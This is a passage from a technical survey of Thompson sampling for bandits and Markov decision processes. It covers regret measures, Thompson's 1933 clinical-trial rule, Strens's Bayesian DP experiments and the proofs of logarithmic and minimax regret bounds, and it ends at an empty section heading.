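# Thompson sampling in reinforcement learning: what has been proved, where it is justified, and what deep networks change

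## The learning problem and how success is measured

Thompson sampling is a rule for making repeated decisions under uncertainty. Before each decision, the learner draws one hypothesis about the world at random, choosing each with its probability given the evidence so far. The learner then acts as if that hypothesis were true. William R. Thompson proposed the rule in 1933 with medical trials in mind. It is now one of the standard approaches to exploration in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions earn.

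Suppose a doctor has two treatments for an illness and many patients to treat one after another. Each patient receives one treatment, and the doctor sees whether that patient recovers, but never what the other treatment would have done. If the doctor always gives the treatment with the better record so far, a few unlucky early results can lead the doctor to abandon the better treatment permanently. If the doctor keeps alternating, half the patients still get the worse treatment long after the evidence has become clear. Websites face the same problem when choosing adverts and page layouts. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, illustrate it with a slot machine that has two levers. After five pulls of each, the left lever has paid $4 on average and the right one $2, a difference due to a single extra $10 payout. The player has ten pulls left and must decide how many to use on the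 right lever. Pulling the right lever is exploration, pulling the left one is exploitation, and every method in this field is a way of dividing pulls between the two.

### Bandits, contexts and Markov decision processes

The simplest formal model is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The learner has N actions, or "arms", to choose from over T rounds. Arm i gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with an unknown average μᵢ. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. The averages stay fixed, and the learner's choice in one round does not affect the rewards available in later rounds.

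In most real problems, the best action varies from case to case. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees some information about the current case (the context), such as a patient's history, and then picks an arm. The average reward depends on both the context and the arm, so the natural benchmark is the best rule for choosing an arm in each context. The learner's choices still do not affect which context comes next.

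A Markov decision process (MDP) removes that last restriction. It has S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s yields a reward with average r(s, a) and moves the learner to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In the episodic version, the learner goes through K episodes of H steps each, starting afresh after each episode. H is called the horizon. Deciding whether to give a drug that relieves symptoms today but makes a relapse more likely next month is a problem of this type, because the harm comes later and in a different state.

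A policy is a rule that gives, for every state and every step, the action to take or a probability for each action. Its value function, Vₕ(s), is the total reward that the policy earns on average from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s. The related function Qₕ(s, a) is the same total when the learner takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. For the best policy, whose value function carries a star, the values obey a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the episode:

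V⋆ₕ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the value after the last step is zero. Anyone who knows r and P can therefore compute the best policy by working back one step at a time. The learner's trouble is that it knows neither. With H = 1 the episodic MDP shrinks to a contextual bandit, and with a single state as well it is an ordinary bandit, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. There are also versions without episodes, in which the learner never returns to a fresh start. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set out the two usual ones: one gives distant rewards less weight, and the other counts the long-run average reward.

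### Beliefs and how data change them

Thompson sampling needs a probability for every hypothesis. The prior is the distribution over hypotheses before the learner sees any data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each hypothesis and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the learner's distribution over hypotheses after seeing the data.

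Statisticians call a prior conjugate to a likelihood when the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior. The standard conjugate prior for success-or-failure data is the Beta distribution, which can be updated by counting successes and failures. A Beta(α, β) prior on an arm's success rate θ has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1). The likelihood of s successes and f failures is proportional to θ^s · (1−θ)^f. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(α + s, β + f), with mean (α + s)/(α + β + s + f).

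*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2018) works through a case with three arms, which could be three banner adverts. All three start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The first advert gets 600 clicks from 1,000 showings, giving a posterior of Beta(601, 401). The second gets 400 clicks from 1,000 showings, giving Beta(401, 601), and the third gets 1 click from 3 showings, giving Beta(2, 3). The second and third both have a posterior mean of 0.4, but the learner should treat them very differently because the third is much less certain. Its standard deviation is 0.2, compared with about 0.015 for the second, and the probability that its true rate is above 0.6 is still about 0.18.

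Transitions in an MDP can have more than two outcomes, so the learner uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to several categories. For example, a treatment might leave a patient better, unchanged or worse. A Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior favours none of the three. The learner adds each observed count to the matching parameter, so after six patients improve and three stay the same, the posterior is Dirichlet(7, 4, 1). The estimated probabilities are then 7/12, 4/12 and 1/12, so "worse" keeps some probability although no patient has got worse yet. A learner in an MDP keeps one such distribution for every state-action pair and draws from all of them to get one complete set of transition probabilities.

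### Regret

Regret is the expected reward that the learner loses compared with always acting optimally. In a bandit, write μ⋆ for the average reward of the best arm and Δᵢ = μ⋆ − μᵢ for the gap of arm i. Each pull of arm i costs Δᵢ, so

regret after T rounds = Σ Δᵢ · E[number of pulls of arm i].

In an episodic MDP, the learner's regret in one episode is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner followed. Total regret is the sum over the K episodes.

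Total regret never falls, so the measure of success is how slowly it grows. If regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of √T is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. This also limits how often the learner can pick a bad arm. In the million-round case, it can pull an arm that is worse than the best by 0.1 at most 1,000/0.1 = 10,000 times, which is 1% of the total. The learner may do badly at the start and keep making occasional mistakes forever, but the share of rounds it spends on bad arms shrinks towards zero.

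Always choosing the arm with the best average so far does not achieve this. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The greedy learner tries each arm once. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on that single trial, and the learner never chooses it again. In every later round, the learner receives 1/4 less than the better arm would give on average, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T.

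### Two simple rivals

The most direct fix is random exploration. The epsilon-greedy rule picks the arm with the best average in most rounds and, with a small probability ε, picks any arm at random. Foster and Rakhlin prove that with a well-chosen ε its regret grows like N^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithms. The exponent comes from balancing the random rounds, which add up to εT to the regret, against the other rounds, which get worse as ε shrinks because the averages are noisier. Reducing ε over time in proportion to 1/t can bring regret down to logarithmic growth, according to the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), but only if ε is tuned using a known lower bound on the smallest gap, which the learner usually doesn't have. Random exploration also ignores what the learner has already found out about each arm. With the three adverts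 above, it would explore the second, which is almost certainly not the best, as often as the third, which might be. This waste can be much worse in an MDP. Consider a chain of states in which one action moves forward, the other makes the reward unreachable, and the only reward is at the end. Random actions reach it with probability 1/2^H, which for H = 20 is about one in a million.

Optimism directs exploration toward what the learner knows little about. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) scores each arm by its average plus a bonus that shrinks as the number of pulls n grows, and picks the arm with the highest score. In Foster and Rakhlin's version the bonus is √(2 log(2NT²/δ)/n), where δ is the probability of failure that the user will tolerate. For the three adverts, with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the scores are about 0.82, 0.62 and 4.4, so UCB shows the third. If that advert's click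 rate stayed near one third, UCB would go back to the first after roughly 200 showings. An arm scores high only if it is good, in which case picking it adds little regret, or if the learner knows little about it, in which case picking it shrinks the bonus. With probability at least 1 − δ, UCB's regret is at most a constant times √(NT log(NT/δ)), and no algorithm can keep its regret below the order of √(NT) on every bandit. Versions for MDPs apply the same idea by deliberately overestimating value functions and acting on those estimates.

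### Three kinds of guarantee

Regret depends on the problem the learner faces, and theorems account for this in different ways. Worst-case regret, also called frequentist regret, is the regret on the hardest fixed problem in a class, such as all bandits with N arms and rewards between 0 and 1. The UCB bound just given is a worst-case bound. The smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve, up to constants or logarithms, is the minimax rate, which for these bandits is √(NT). Bayesian regret is the average regret over problems drawn from the learner's prior. An instance-dependent bound concerns one fixed problem and uses that problem's features. For UCB it is of the order of log(NT/δ)/Δᵢ, summed over the suboptimal arms. This bound grows only logarithmically with T, and no algorithm that does well on all problems can achieve slower growth.

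Bayesian regret and worst-case regret can differ greatly, as a small example shows. A doctor will treat 10,000 patients and knows that the standard treatment cures half of them. A new drug almost certainly cures 40%, but under the doctor's prior there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it cures 90%. Suppose the doctor never tries it. If the drug cures 40%, the regret is zero. If it cures 90%, the regret is 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 lost cures. The Bayesian regret is therefore 4,000 / 100,000 = 0.04 of a cure. Trying the drug even once would lose an average of 0.1 of a cure if it cures 40%, which is already more than 0.04, so under this prior no policy has lower Bayesian regret than never trying it. Yet the worst-case regret of the same policy is 4,000, and it grows in proportion to the number of patients.

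Thompson sampling with this prior does hardly better in the rare case. It tries the drug only when it draws the rare hypothesis, and the chance that this never happens in 10,000 rounds is about 90%, so its expected regret there exceeds 3,600 cures. Bubeck and Liu (2013) prove in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that, whatever the prior, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is at most 14√(NT), here about 1,980. The two results are compatible because Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, in which the rare case has almost no weight. Less extreme priors can also increase regret. In simulations with two actions and 10,000 rounds, *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) found that under a poor prior, regret on the true model rose in proportion to √(1/p), where p is the prior probability of that model. UCB uses no prior, and its instance-dependent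 bound is smaller in the doctor's rare case than in the common one, because a gap of 0.4 is easier to detect than a gap of 0.1. A Bayesian guarantee is therefore useful only to the extent that the prior describes the problems the learner will meet.

Most published bounds are written in a shorthand that omits some factors. O(√(NT)) means "at most some constant times √(NT)", and the constant can be large. Bubeck and Liu's upper bound is 14√(NT), and they also show that for some prior, every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(NT)/20. These two bounds have the same order but differ by a factor of 280. A tilde over the O means that logarithmic factors are dropped too, so UCB's √(NT log(NT/δ)) becomes Õ(√(NT)). With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the missing factor is about 4. Neither symbol normally omits powers of N, S, A, H or the dimension d, which account for most of the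 differences between competing bounds. Bounds also depend on the scale of the rewards. Foster and Rakhlin cap the total reward of an episode at 1, while many other authors allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, which can multiply the same regret by H.

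## The rule as Thompson and Strens stated it

William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, began with a problem of small samples. A doctor who has tried two treatments on a handful of patients has some evidence about which is better, but not nearly enough to settle it, and must treat more patients before more evidence arrives. The standard approach today is to divide patients equally between the two treatments and analyse the results only once the sample is large. In *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) calculate that a trial of a new blood-pressure drug needs about 190 patients per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 5 mmHg, which means that about 190 people get the worse treatment.

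Thompson objected to requiring a large sample before letting data guide treatment, because no number of observations removes all doubt. In a passage quoted in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019), he saw nothing wrong with using data, "however meagre, as a guide to action required before more can be collected". He expected this to matter most where data accumulate slowly or the individuals treated are valuable.

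### The probability that one treatment is better

Most of Thompson's 1933 paper in *Biometrika*, *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, is about the calculation that its title describes. He gave each treatment's unknown success rate a uniform prior and asked for the posterior probability that one rate is higher than the other. The answer is a finite sum of binomial coefficients. Suppose treatment A has had s_A successes and f_A failures in n_A trials, and B has had s_B and f_B in n_B trials. In one modern form of the result,

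P(θ_B > θ_A) = Σ C(s_A + s_B + 1, j) · C(f_A + f_B + 1, n_B + 1 − j) / C(n_A + n_B + 2, n_B + 1),

where the sum runs over j from 0 to s_B and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

If A has 3 successes in 4 trials and B has 1 in 2, their posteriors are Beta(4, 2), with mean 2/3, and Beta(2, 2), with mean 1/2. We can find the probability that B is better by counting, which also shows where the formula comes from. If five points fall at random between 0 and 1, the fourth smallest has a Beta(4, 2) distribution. The second smallest of three such points has a Beta(2, 2) distribution. So the probability that B's rate exceeds A's is the probability that, with all eight points in order, A's fourth comes before B's second. This happens exactly when at most one of B's points is among the first five. B's three points can occupy the eight positions in 56 equally likely ways. In one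 of them, none of B's points is among the first five, and in 15, exactly one is. The probability is therefore 16/56, or 2/7.

This figure depends on the uniform prior, which is questionable for medicine. Sokolova and colleagues point out that it makes a 95% response rate as likely as a 50% one and gives the difference between two treatments a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points, when real drugs often differ by only a few. A doctor who expected rates near one half and started from Beta(10, 10) for both treatments would put the probability that B is better at about 0.39 after the same six results. Thompson's method works with either prior, but under the uniform one, results from a few patients shift the treatment split much further.

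### How Thompson proposed to divide the patients

Thompson considered two treatments, with P the probability that the first is better. He suggested giving the first treatment to a fraction f(P) of the patients who arrive before the next analysis, and the second to the rest. Alternatively, the doctor could choose each patient's treatment at random, giving the first with probability f(P). Thompson allowed f to be any increasing function with values between 0 and 1, so he described a family of rules. The rule now named after him is the one with f(P) = P.

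Clinical statisticians still use other members of the family. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (2025), on a large breast cancer trial, describes the usual practice as linking the randomisation probability to the posterior probability through a monotone function. A popular choice, according to *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025), is

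f(P) = P^c / (P^c + (1 − P)^c).

With c = 1 this is Thompson sampling, and with c = 0 it is equal division. In the example, B's share is 2/7, or about 0.29, when c = 1. It rises to 0.39 when c = 1/2 and falls to 0.14 when c = 2. As c grows, the rule comes close to always giving the treatment that is more likely to be better.

Thompson derived the probability P, but he only suggested the rule for dividing patients. He thought it would save many people from the worse treatment, and he did not claim that it was the best possible rule. He did not prove that a doctor who followed it would eventually settle on the better treatment, nor did he bound the number of patients who would get the worse one in the meantime.

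His expectation of a saving is easy to confirm for a single patient. The probability that the next patient gets the worse treatment is

f(P) · (1 − P) + (1 − f(P)) · P = 1/2 − (2f(P) − 1)(2P − 1)/2.

Equal division gives 1/2. Any f that assigns more than half the patients to the treatment more likely to be better gives less than 1/2. In the example, Thompson sampling gives 20/49, or about 0.41. This is an average over the doctor's beliefs, so a particular trial can still go badly. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling* warns that the rule may make patients more likely to get an inferior treatment than equal randomisation would, especially when the treatments differ little. It proposes putting some prior probability on the two treatments being equally effective. Setting that probability to one divides patients equally, and setting it to zero gives Thompson sampling.

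### Drawing one hypothesis instead of computing the probability

With two treatments and a Beta posterior for each, P is easy to compute. With many arms, the probability that arm i is best is an integral over all the values its rate could take, weighted at each value by the chance that every other arm's rate is lower. More complicated models may have no usable formula. Thompson sampling avoids the calculation by drawing one value for each arm's rate from the posterior and picking the arm with the highest draw.

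This gives each arm exactly the right probability. Let θ be the full list of true success rates, and let θ̃ be the list the learner draws. Given the data, θ and θ̃ have the same distribution, because the posterior is by definition the learner's distribution for θ. The learner picks arm i when i is the best arm under θ̃. Hence

P(the learner picks i | data) = P(i is best under θ̃ | data) = P(i is best under θ | data).

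If two arms can tie for best, the equality holds as long as the same tie-breaking rule applies on both sides. The arms need not be independent, nor the rewards binary. The equality also holds when the learner draws a whole MDP and follows the best policy for it, in which case the learner follows each policy with the posterior probability that it is optimal.

The property is called probability matching because Thompson sampling chooses each treatment with a probability equal to its probability of being best. The name can be misread as meaning that the rule divides patients in proportion to success rates. In the example, the posterior means are 2/3 and 1/2, and dividing in that proportion would give B 3/7 of the patients, however much data those means were based on. The probability of being best can change with more data even if the averages do not. If A had 30 successes in 40 trials and B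 had 10 in 20, the raw success rates would be the same as before, but B's share under Thompson sampling would drop from 29% to about 3%.

### Greedy choice and optimism on the same six results

A greedy doctor gives treatment A to the next patient and switches to B only if A's posterior mean falls below B's, as it would after three failures in a row.

UCB can make the opposite choice. In the version in Jacko's survey, the bonus is √(α · ln(t + 1)/n), where t is the number of patients treated so far, n is the number given that arm, and α is a constant. With α = 2, the value in the original algorithm, A scores 1.74 and B scores 1.89, so the next patient gets B. But in Jacko's experiments α = 0.18 performed about best, and with that value A scores 1.05 and B scores 0.92, so the next patient gets A. On these data, UCB's choice therefore depends on a constant that the user has to set. Thompson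 sampling has no such constant, but the prior affects its choice in a similar way.

Giving B to the next patient lowers the expected number of successes by 1/6 of a success, the difference between the posterior means. Thompson sampling gives B two times in seven, so the average reduction is 1/21, or about 0.05 of a success. In return, the doctor learns something about B.

The rules also differ when results are slow to arrive. Suppose 70 patients need treatment before the doctor sees another outcome. The greedy rule gives all 70 of them A. Unmodified UCB gives all 70 whichever arm scored higher at the start. Thompson sampling gives A to about 50 and B to about 20. Randomness also helps guard against bias in medicine, as Jacko describes. When a rule is deterministic, staff who know the results so far can work out which treatment comes next, and that knowledge can bias whom they enrol and how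 they judge the outcome.

### Neglect and rediscovery

Thompson published a second paper in 1935, extending the problem to more than two treatments. For decades, his work had little influence on the mathematics of sequential decisions. When Robbins (1952) formulated the two-armed problem again in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, he presented the subject as a theory only then being created. Jacko concludes that Robbins was apparently unaware of Thompson. Robbins considered a rule that repeats a treatment after a success and switches after a failure. If the success rates are 3/4 and 1/2, runs on the better treatment average four patients and runs on the worse average two, so a third of all patients get the worse treatment, however long the trial continues. Thompson's rule, which uses the whole record, does not have this defect.

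The problem was by then notoriously hard. Peter Whittle, a British statistician, recalled a wartime suggestion that the Allies drop it over Germany "as the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". Much of the later work went into finding the exact optimum. Richard Bellman showed in 1956 how to compute it by working backwards from the last patient, but this took so much computation that a 1964 program on a Univac computer handled only 25 rounds. John Gittins and David Jones found in 1974 that when patients arrive forever and later successes count for less, the optimal choice can be found by scoring each arm separately.

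Thompson sampling is not optimal in this sense, because it ignores how many patients remain. With one patient left, the best choice in the example is A, yet the rule still picks B two times in seven. This may be partly why theorists passed it over. Differences in vocabulary probably contributed too. Jacko lists eight fields that describe the same problem in different words, and notes that biostatisticians, whose work on adaptive randomisation goes back to Thompson, seldom use the word "bandit".

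Jeremy Wyatt's 1997 doctoral thesis is usually credited with the first proof that the rule converges on the best arm in a bandit. Malcolm Strens, at Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, extended the idea to MDPs in 2000 without citing Thompson. The technology industry adopted it about ten years later. In 2010 Steven Scott of Google advocated it, under the name "randomized probability matching", for companies that keep testing product features after launch. In 2011 Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li reported good results in online advertising and urged researchers to use the rule as a standard baseline.

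### Strens's version for Markov decision processes

Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, introduces his method with a two-armed bandit. The learner draws an expected reward for each action from the posterior, takes the action with the higher draw, updates the posterior, and draws again before the next choice. This is Thompson's rule with f(P) = P. Strens then extends it to a learner that moves between states.

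Strens samples a complete MDP, which he calls a hypothesis. For every state-action pair, the learner draws a set of transition probabilities and a mean and standard deviation for the immediate reward, which he assumes is normally distributed. It then computes the optimal policy for the sampled MDP by dynamic programming, the backward calculation of values described earlier, adapted to rewards that count for less the later they arrive. To save time, the calculation starts from the values for the best-fitting MDP and first updates the states whose values are likely to change most. The learner follows the resulting policy, records what happens, and later draws a new hypothesis.

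Strens keeps each hypothesis for a whole trial, his word for an episode. If the task has no natural end, he draws a new one every N steps, with N set by how far ahead the learner needs to plan. He considered keeping the hypothesis this long the new part of his approach. Richard Dearden, Nir Friedman and David Andre had already sampled MDPs from a posterior in 1999, but they resampled as often as possible. Strens argued that a learner can test a hypothesis only by following a coherent course of action. In the 20-step chain from the previous section, if moving forward is the best action in half of the hypotheses the learner draws, a learner that redraws at every step reaches the end with probability 1/2^20, no better than acting at random, while one that keeps a single draw for the whole trial reaches it half the time.

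He tested the method, under the name Bayesian DP, on three small problems:

- Chain has five states. One action moves forward and earns 10 at each step once the agent is at the far end, while the other earns 2 and returns it to the start. With probability 0.2 the agent's action has the opposite effect.
- Loop has two circuits of five steps that share a starting state. One pays 1 per circuit and the other pays 2, but a wrong action partway round the better circuit sends the agent back with nothing.
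- Maze has 264 states. The agent collects flags on the way to a goal, where it earns one point per flag, and it sometimes slips sideways.

The fairest comparison is with what Strens calls heuristic DP, which also learns a model and plans with it but explores by sometimes taking the least-tried action. Q-learning, which learns action values without a model, is a weaker baseline because it makes less use of each observation. The table gives the average reward in the first, second and eighth phases of learning. A phase is 1,000 steps in Chain and Loop and 20,000 in Maze.

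| Problem (optimum per phase) | Q-learning with random exploration | Heuristic DP | Bayesian DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (3,677) | 1,594 / 1,597 / 1,602 | 2,855 / 3,450 / 3,635 | 3,158 / 3,611 / 3,643 |
| Loop (400) | 337 / 392 / 399.4 | 314 / 376 / 394 | 377 / 397.5 / 399.5 |
| Maze (about 1,860 to 1,900) | 655 / 1,135 / 1,147 | 1,508 / 1,800 / 1,856 | 750 / 1,763 / 1,864 |

In Chain and Loop, Bayesian DP learned fastest and ended close to the optimum. In Maze, it collected half as much reward as heuristic DP in the first phase and was still behind in the second. By the eighth, it was ahead by 8 points per phase. At that rate it would need about 100 more phases, or two million steps, to recover what it had lost in the first two. Strens reports the early deficit but stresses the better final policy. Heuristic DP had lower regret in Maze over any run of moderate length.

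Strens also considered drawing several hypotheses at once. Averaging their predictions, or letting them vote on an action, would make the learner exploit more. Taking the highest prediction for each action would make it explore more, much as optimistic methods do. He did not test these variants and suspected they might reduce the consistency that comes from following a single hypothesis.

Strens's sampler was an approximation. For each state-action pair, it allowed only the next states the learner had already seen follow that pair, plus one other chosen at random. He acknowledged that this restricted family might not contain the true posterior, and argued that the restriction would loosen as the learner saw more transitions.

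Strens states that the method always converges to the optimal policy when the states are discrete and the environment does not change. He argues that the method represents all uncertainty explicitly and that the posterior narrows to a point as data accumulate. This is not yet a proof, because the posterior for a state-action pair narrows only if the learner keeps visiting that pair. A proof would have to show that the sampled policies return often enough to every pair that could matter. Convergence also does not limit the reward lost along the way, since a learner may take millions of steps to converge.

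## Guarantees when the arms are unrelated

When a bandit's arms are unrelated, a result from one arm reveals nothing about the others. For this case, there is now a proof of the kind that Strens lacked. With success-or-failure rewards, Thompson sampling returns to the best arm often enough after a bad start, and in the long run its regret grows at the slowest rate theoretically possible. The proofs treat the true success rates as fixed numbers and the Beta prior as part of the algorithm, so the guarantee holds whether or not anyone believes the prior.

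### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how much exploration a bandit requires. Their bound applies to consistent learners, whose expected number of pulls of each inferior arm grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in the class. This condition excludes a learner that always pulls arm 1, which has no regret when arm 1 happens to be best. For success-or-failure rewards and large T, a consistent learner needs at least about

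log T / d(μᵢ, μ⋆)

pulls of each inferior arm i, where log is the natural logarithm and

d(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The quantity d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence one result from an arm with success rate p gives, on average, against the hypothesis that the rate is q.

If two arms have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.1 successes on average. Since d(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204, regret grows like (0.1/0.0204) log T, or about 4.9 log T. At T = 10,000, that is about 450 pulls of the worse arm and 45 lost successes.

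The logarithm comes from the evidence the learner needs before it can neglect an arm. Each pull of the worse arm multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5 over 0.6 by about 1.02 on average, so after 450 pulls the odds are about 10,000 to 1. Suppose the learner stopped pulling the arm at odds of 100 to 1, after 225 pulls. On another problem, where this arm's true rate is slightly above 0.6, it would then wrongly stop pulling the best arm in about one run in 100, and its expected regret there would grow in proportion to T. To avoid this, the learner must require odds that grow with T.

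The inferior arm's rate comes first in d because the data come from that arm. The tutorial by Russo, Van Roy and colleagues reverses the order. Here that only changes the constant from 4.90 to 4.97, but with rates of 0.01 and 0.1 it would halve the bound.

### How Thompson sampling reaches the bound

Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, gave the first proof that the regret of Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically. They explain why the usual argument for UCB does not apply. Once a UCB learner has pulled the inferior arm often enough to know its success rate, it rarely pulls that arm again, because the exploration bonus raises the best arm's score even after a bad start. Thompson sampling has no such bonus, so if the best arm has had only a few pulls and most of them failed, its posterior draws tend to be low. The learner may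 then keep choosing the inferior arm, even after thousands of pulls have made that arm's success rate clear.

They solved this by counting the rounds between one pull of the best arm and the next. For two arms, this gave a regret bound of order log T/Δ + 1/Δ³, with large constants. The proof sets aside the first 24 · log T/Δ² pulls of the inferior arm. When the gap Δ is 0.1 and T is 10,000 rounds, that is about 22,000 pulls, more than in the whole experiment.

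Emilie Kaufmann, Nathaniel Korda and Rémi Munos proved in 2012 that Thompson sampling matches the Lai–Robbins constant for success-or-failure rewards, settling a question open since Thompson's paper. They showed that by round t the learner has almost always pulled the best arm more than t^b times, for some power b between 0 and 1, which is enough for its posterior to become accurate. Later that year, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) reached the same constant with a simpler proof in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*. They choose two thresholds x and y between the success rates of an inferior arm i and the best arm, with μᵢ < x < y < μ⋆, and sort the pulls of arm i by what caused them.

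In some rounds, arm i's observed average is above x and so overestimates its true rate μᵢ. The probability of such an error falls exponentially as the arm is pulled more, so the expected number of times arm i is pulled in these rounds is at most 1/d(x, μᵢ) + 1, however long the experiment lasts.

In other rounds the average is accurate but the posterior draw lands above y. After log T/d(x, y) pulls, the posterior is narrow enough that a draw above y has probability at most 1/T in each round, which adds at most one more pull in expectation over the whole run. The entire logarithmic term comes from this case, and it approaches the Lai–Robbins expression as x approaches μᵢ and y approaches μ⋆.

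That leaves the rounds in which arm i's average and draw are both low enough, and the learner pulls arm i only because the best arm's draw is also below y. Let p be the probability, given the history, that the best arm's draw exceeds y. If the highest draw among the inferior arms is below y, the best arm's draw exceeds it with probability at least p. The chance of pulling arm i in this way is therefore at most (1 − p)/p times the chance of pulling the best arm. Since p changes only when the learner pulls the best arm, the expected number of such pulls of arm i between one pull of the best arm and the next is at most 1/p − 1. It remains to show that these expected numbers add up to a finite total.

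Early failures can make the learner wait a long time before it tries the best arm again. Suppose the two arms have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, and y = 0.55. After k failures and no successes, the best arm's posterior is Beta(1, k + 1), and its sample exceeds y with probability p = 0.45^(k+1). After five straight failures, p is 0.0083, so the learner may wait about 120 rounds before it tries the arm again. But the best arm starts with five failures only about 1% of the time, so this case adds 1.2 rounds to the expected wait. Each further failure multiplies the wait by 1/0.45, or about 2.2, and the probability of the run by 0.4, so the contribution to the expected wait shrinks by about 11%. Together, all such runs of opening failures add at most 1/(0.6 − y) = 20 rounds, however long the experiment lasts.

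The spread of the posterior keeps this total finite. As failures accumulate, the posterior still gives high success rates enough probability that the waits grow more slowly than the probability of that many failures shrinks. Agrawal and Goyal do the same calculation for every possible number of successes. With Δ′ = μ⋆ − y, they find that the average of 1/p is at most 1 + 3/Δ′ during the first few pulls of the best arm and then falls quickly towards 1.

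Their final bound holds for every ε between 0 and 1:

regret ≤ (1 + ε) · Σ Δᵢ · log T / d(μᵢ, μ⋆) + O(N/ε²).

The last term has unstated constants that depend on the gaps. It also grows as ε shrinks, because y then moves closer to the best arm's rate. The theorem therefore shows how fast regret eventually grows, but it does not guarantee a regret near 45 in the first 10,000 rounds.

A conversion from the 2011 paper handles other rewards between 0 and 1. After receiving a reward r, the learner flips a coin that comes up heads with probability r, and records heads as a success and tails as a failure. This leaves each arm's average reward unchanged, so the regret bounds still hold. But the coin adds noise, so an arm that always gives 0.5 looks like one that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The constant that is optimal for success-or-failure rewards may therefore be far from optimal for the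 original rewards.

### The worst case and clipped draws

A regret bound of order log T/Δ is weak when Δ is tiny, but each wrong pull then loses little reward. Agrawal and Goyal use this fact to derive a worst-case bound from the same proof. They place each threshold a third of the gap away from the nearer rate, which limits the loss from arm i to the order of log T/Δᵢ. Pulls of arms with gaps below √(N log T/T) lose less than that per round, so they lose less than √(NT log T) over T rounds. Each remaining arm loses at most about √(T log T/N), and there are fewer than N of them, so together they also lose at most about √(NT log T). The worst-case regret is therefore at most of order √(NT log T).

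The minimax regret for N arms and T rounds grows as √(NT). If the gaps between the best arm and the others are about √(N/T), T rounds allow too few pulls of each arm to find the best one reliably, and missing it adds about √(NT) to the regret. The bound for Thompson sampling is larger by a factor of √(log T), which is about 3 for 10,000 rounds.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020) report in *MOTS* that Agrawal and Goyal later proved that Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors has worst-case regret of order √(NT log N), with a matching lower bound. Part of the excess over √(NT) is therefore unavoidable for this version of the rule. The √(log N) factor arises because, with many arms, one of them is likely to draw an unusually high value in any given round. Bubeck and Liu's bound has no such factor because it concerns Bayesian regret.

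Jin and colleagues close the gap by capping high draws. Their algorithm, MOTS (minimax optimal Thompson sampling), draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average, with variance 1/(ρn) after n pulls. Any draw above

average + √((α/n) · log(T/(Nn)))

is replaced by that cap, and the logarithm counts as zero once n exceeds T/N. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds, ρ = 0.8 and α = 4, the cap is 3.8 standard deviations above the average after 10 pulls, 2.7 after 100 and 1.5 after 500. From 1,000 pulls onwards, a draw cannot exceed the average at all. For ρ between 1/2 and 1 and α of at least 4, Jin and colleagues prove a worst-case regret of order √(NT), apart from the cost of trying each arm once.

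The improvement has drawbacks. The user must know T in advance, and because the draws no longer come from a posterior, the learner no longer chooses each arm with the probability that it is best. On a fixed problem with Gaussian rewards, the long-run regret of MOTS also exceeds the Lai–Robbins bound by a factor of 1/ρ. A variant called MOTS-J, which samples from a different distribution, meets both the Lai–Robbins bound and the minimax rate for Gaussian rewards. *Finite-Time Regret of Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Exponential Family Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) extends this result to a broader class that includes success-or-failure rewards. Its algorithm changes the sampling distribution and sometimes uses an arm's average instead of a draw.

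In practice, users may prefer settings that the theorem does not cover. *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) compared MOTS with standard algorithms over 2,000 rounds of Gaussian rewards. MOTS had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, but with α = 1.5 instead of the 4 that the theorem requires. The result supports clipping as a heuristic but does not test the version of MOTS that has the guarantee.

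### Priors that break the guarantee

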